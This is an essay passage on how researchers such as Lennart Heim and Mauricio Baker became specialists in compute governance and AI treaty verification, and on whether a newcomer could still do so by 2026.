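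## How people who specialised quickly did it, and whether it still works

Heim is the best-documented example of someone who specialised quickly in compute governance, and he came to it as an engineer. He had studied computer engineering in Aachen and Zurich, built embedded systems (small computers inside other devices), and researched how to run machine learning on devices with little computing power. He told Wiblin and Harris that he'd had little contact with policy. He had once dropped AI because he thought that, as a hardware engineer, he could only build better AI chips, which seemed bad. He returned to it when he noticed how much compute mattered to AI progress.

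### Heim's 300 hours

Heim's first notable work on the topic was *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of four posts. The part on governance, *Compute governance and conclusions*, came out on 14 October 2021. He estimated that the work took "roughly 300 hours" of research and writing, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks. He did it within a Stanford programme on existential risk and called it a "research trial" to find out whether the topic suited him. One of his two mentors worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, and the other at the hardware company Fathom Radiant, so he could ask about both policy and hardware.

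The series already argued that compute is unusually easy to govern. Heim credited the main points to Anderljung and Carlier, who had published a list of research ideas for AI governance that same year, so someone had written the question down by then, although Heim remembers finding almost nothing when he first searched. He added a dataset on progress in machine learning. He also thought it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly in the coming decades, and perhaps legally class it as weapons. The US introduced its chip controls less than a year later.

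Recognition took somewhat longer than the 300 hours. By the following summer, GovAI had a three-person policy team and listed Heim as its specialist in compute governance. After the export controls, Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, introduced Heim as the author of a reading list that Schneider had been "obsessed with" for weeks. GovAI's profile page, *Lennart Heim*, lists submissions to British and American government consultations on computing resources. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) appeared a little over two years after the series, with Sastry and Heim among its corresponding authors. Heim went on to lead the compute team at RAND, a large American think tank, and now works independently.

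He took about ten months to go from the series to being GovAI's specialist, and presumably spent much of that time on compute as well. Six months would be a fair, even generous, estimate for his first useful publication, but too short for his recognition as a specialist.

### Baker, Shavit and a graduate student

Ngo left nuclear arms control off his list of topics without an expert because of a paper by Mauricio Baker. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) noted that other researchers had compared AI with nuclear weapons, but apparently none had looked closely at verification, or how treaty members check up on one another. He was at Stanford at the time. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Mauricio Baker*, lists two Stanford degrees, a bachelor's in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science.

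Baker reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, but some weaker predecessors had failed. For example, inspectors of civil nuclear sites used to concentrate on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments then made the system much stricter.

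He concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than problems states had already managed, if engineers developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and governments set up a limited system early and expanded it later. By his rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

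Baker's account of how nuclear verification works rests mainly on one textbook and the text of the treaties. A nuclear inspector would have known most of it already. The new part was applying it to AI chips, which is the kind of contribution Ngo had in mind. The paper has a publication date but no start date, so it can't show how many months such work takes. Baker then spent two years at RAND and began a doctorate in Oxford's engineering department. He had already met Ngo's standard for expertise, but that much further study suggests he saw a good deal left to learn.

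Yonadav Shavit, whose paper on monitoring compute Ngo and Heim both recommended, learned the topic during a doctorate, so his case is evidence for years of study more than for months. According to his MATS profile, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, he wrote his computer science thesis on ways to verify claims about large training runs. Baker relied on Shavit's research for the idea that chips could carry the verification mechanisms. OpenAI hired Shavit as a technical policy researcher, and he later moved to its national security policy team.

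A less successful, or at least less finished, example is a graduate student who worked close to quantum computing hardware. Around the beginning of 2021, the student spent about 100 hours investigating whether to move into AI hardware, and posted the results online. The student produced a career plan and a useful overview of the possible work, from forecasting to hardware security. People in the field replied to the post, including one who was already producing hardware forecasts and offered to talk.

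The student's judgement was less reliable. A well-known forecast of AI progress had just come out, and the student initially thought that one more hardware expert wouldn't improve such forecasts much. The forecaster disagreed, explaining that the estimate used the sale price of chips, which leaves out the cost of power, data centres and networking. The student had already suspected that a specialist might notice such omissions, but hadn't found this one in 100 hours. The resulting plan included a course, an internship, a policy fellowship and possibly five years in industry before a senior government research job.

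### Whether the training or the study did the work

All four had technical training before they began, so we can't tell from their records what months of study would do for someone without it. Thomas Hochman, who became well known in Washington within a year of leaving college, comes closest to a counterexample, but his subject was energy, and he had the political luck described earlier.

Heim wrote in the series that, even after 300 hours, he was more confident in his existing views on hardware engineering than in his new conclusions about what the trends meant for AI progress. Someone without a hardware background would have had only the new conclusions to rely on.

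A degree in computer engineering was clearly not enough to make someone a specialist in compute governance, since thousands of engineers knew as much about chips as Heim did and didn't write anything like his series. The central policy argument also needed less engineering than one might expect. A lawyer could have pointed out that chips sit in large buildings and come from a few companies, though a lawyer would probably have struggled with the accompanying dataset and discussion of chip designs.

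Hernandez described a similar combination to 80,000 Hours. He said that someone with a background in hardware who added a master's in public policy would be "one of the most credentialed people there is", and that this could happen pretty quickly. The advantage came from having two kinds of knowledge that few people combined. It was quick only for someone who already knew hardware, which takes longer to learn, and even then a master's usually takes a year or two.

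Working alone seems to have been less common. Heim, Baker and Shavit were all attached to a university when they did the work that made them known, and Heim had his two mentors. Heim's series was a broad survey, written before Ngo advised choosing a narrow question. Heim admitted that it could have focused on one and said he planned to narrow down afterwards. Baker's paper, a narrow case study, is much closer to Ngo's advice. Both approaches worked, so the choice between them may matter less than Ngo thought, at least in a field where hardly anyone had written either kind of work.

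### The people nobody hears about

Heim and Baker are known because they succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to a newcomer's chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people became specialists after a few months of study. The next person's chances would look excellent if six had tried, but poor if 200 had. The five success stories would read the same in both cases, and most of the other 195 people would have gone back to their old jobs without writing about it. Heim learned about the predecessors who had got stuck only after he had joined the field.

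Success stories are selected for topics that became important, as well as for people who did well. Heim published on compute a year before the US government made it a central part of its China policy, and he had guessed that tighter export rules were decades away. Someone equally able might have spent the same 300 hours on a topic that no government took up, and podcast hosts would not have been obsessed with the reading list. A newcomer who copies Heim's method still can't control whether policy will make the topic important.

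Fellowship organisers know how many people started, so they could calculate a success rate, but a high rate among alumni would partly result from whom they admitted. When an undergraduate asked about openings at GovAI in 2022, the head of its policy team said it might take particularly promising undergraduates as fellows, but he expected it to do best with people who had either a lot of context on AI governance or relevant experience from another field. Someone from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own fellowships of three to five months, was more encouraging. That team hired almost entirely on work tests and interviews, and had sometimes taken people during or right after their first degree, although experience often helped candidates in the tests.

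A fair estimate of a fellowship's effect would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If both groups did equally well later, the fellowship would have been good at spotting talent but added little to it. To test the claim about leading specialists, the estimate would also have to count how many alumni become people whom officials consult, since many might find jobs in AI governance without reaching that level.

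### How crowded the field has become

Speaking to 200 or 300 people at a conference in May 2025, Heim recalled that technical AI policy had been a niche four or five years earlier. In mid-2023, Grunewald had counted at most about three dozen people in compute governance and hardware forecasting. The two figures don't show tenfold growth, because attending a conference takes much less commitment than a full-time job and the conference covered more subjects. Heim was delighted that hardware engineers had come to Washington, some of them carrying chips to demonstrate. Their presence may matter more to a newcomer than the size of the audience, because the newcomer's lead had depended on such people staying away.

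Mainstream think tanks, whose absence Heim had noted in 2023, have arrived too. In the second half of November and the first days of December 2026, at least four prominent policy organisations published on controls over chips and compute:

- For the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, covered a new US rule meant to stop China from using advanced compute remotely.
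- At the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, criticised Washington for protecting loopholes that China can exploit.
- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compared the likely results of striking deals with China and of enforcing the controls strictly.
- For the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, took up what was still unclear after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that may have reached China.

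Ngo's 2023 list of topics without an expert included gaps in the export controls. A newcomer who wrote about those gaps today would compete with organisations that senators' staff already read.

Even if nobody else had joined the field, a newcomer would need longer to catch up now than in 2023. Assume, as before, that each specialist splits the week evenly among four topics while she works full time on one. She overtakes them once her months on the topic exceed a quarter of their months in the field. If they had been working for a year when she started in mid-2023, she needed just over four months, because by then they would have spent 16 months in the field, four of them on her topic. If she starts in December 2026, the same people will have been working for four and a half years. She will then need more than 18 months, because after 18 months they will have spent 72 months in the field,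 18 of them on her topic.

On these assumptions, she always needs a third of the time the specialists have already spent, so a year-old topic would again take her four months. The 2023 advice may therefore still work for new topics if she finds them early. The rule on remote access shows how hard that is, because established experts were discussing it in public almost from the start.

### Where there is still room

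Heim named verification as an area that needed more people. He said the public mostly takes AI companies' word for what they do, which might be all right for now but not in the long run. He wanted ways to check on companies at home as well as on other countries, and hoped to see more such work at a conference in a year or two.

More people have worked on the historical side of verification since Baker wrote. Seventeen months after his paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and looked at cases where states had broken the rules. In July 2026 arms control specialists were writing about AI themselves. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) described the leading AI companies as able to change global security faster than states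 can design regulations. A newcomer with a textbook on nuclear treaties would now find others already working on this subject.

The engineering side seems to have more room for newcomers. Baker wrote in 2023 that an AI treaty would need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing what their owners were doing with them. Two years later Heim was still urging engineers in particular to work on verification. The gap has probably lasted because the work is difficult and the people who can do it have well-paid jobs elsewhere. An engineer with a background in hardware security might now be in a similar position to Heim's in 2021. A philosophy graduate would find it harder to specialise quickly than in 2023, when reading carefully and writing clearly about a neglected comparison could be enough.

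That kind of paper may also become less valuable as AI does more of the research. One of Heim's current projects is trying to get AI to do policy work like his own. If he succeeds, anyone could quickly produce a competent survey of old treaties, and writing one would do little for a newcomer's standing.

It is now easier to learn from the people who specialised first. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and its website profile *Mauricio Baker* mentions Baker's interest in policy options that the field might be overlooking. Six months under Baker would probably teach a newcomer more than six months alone with his textbook did in 2023. But she would start out ranking below her supervisor, who is also looking for neglected topics.

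Some openings appear because people leave or change subjects. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that technologists who go to work in Congress often don't stay, since companies like Google offer better hours and a nicer cafeteria. Shavit moved from research on verification to broader national security policy, and Heim has left RAND and is deciding what to work on next. After a specialist moves on, officials still have questions about the old topic, and they may turn to whoever has been working on it most recently.
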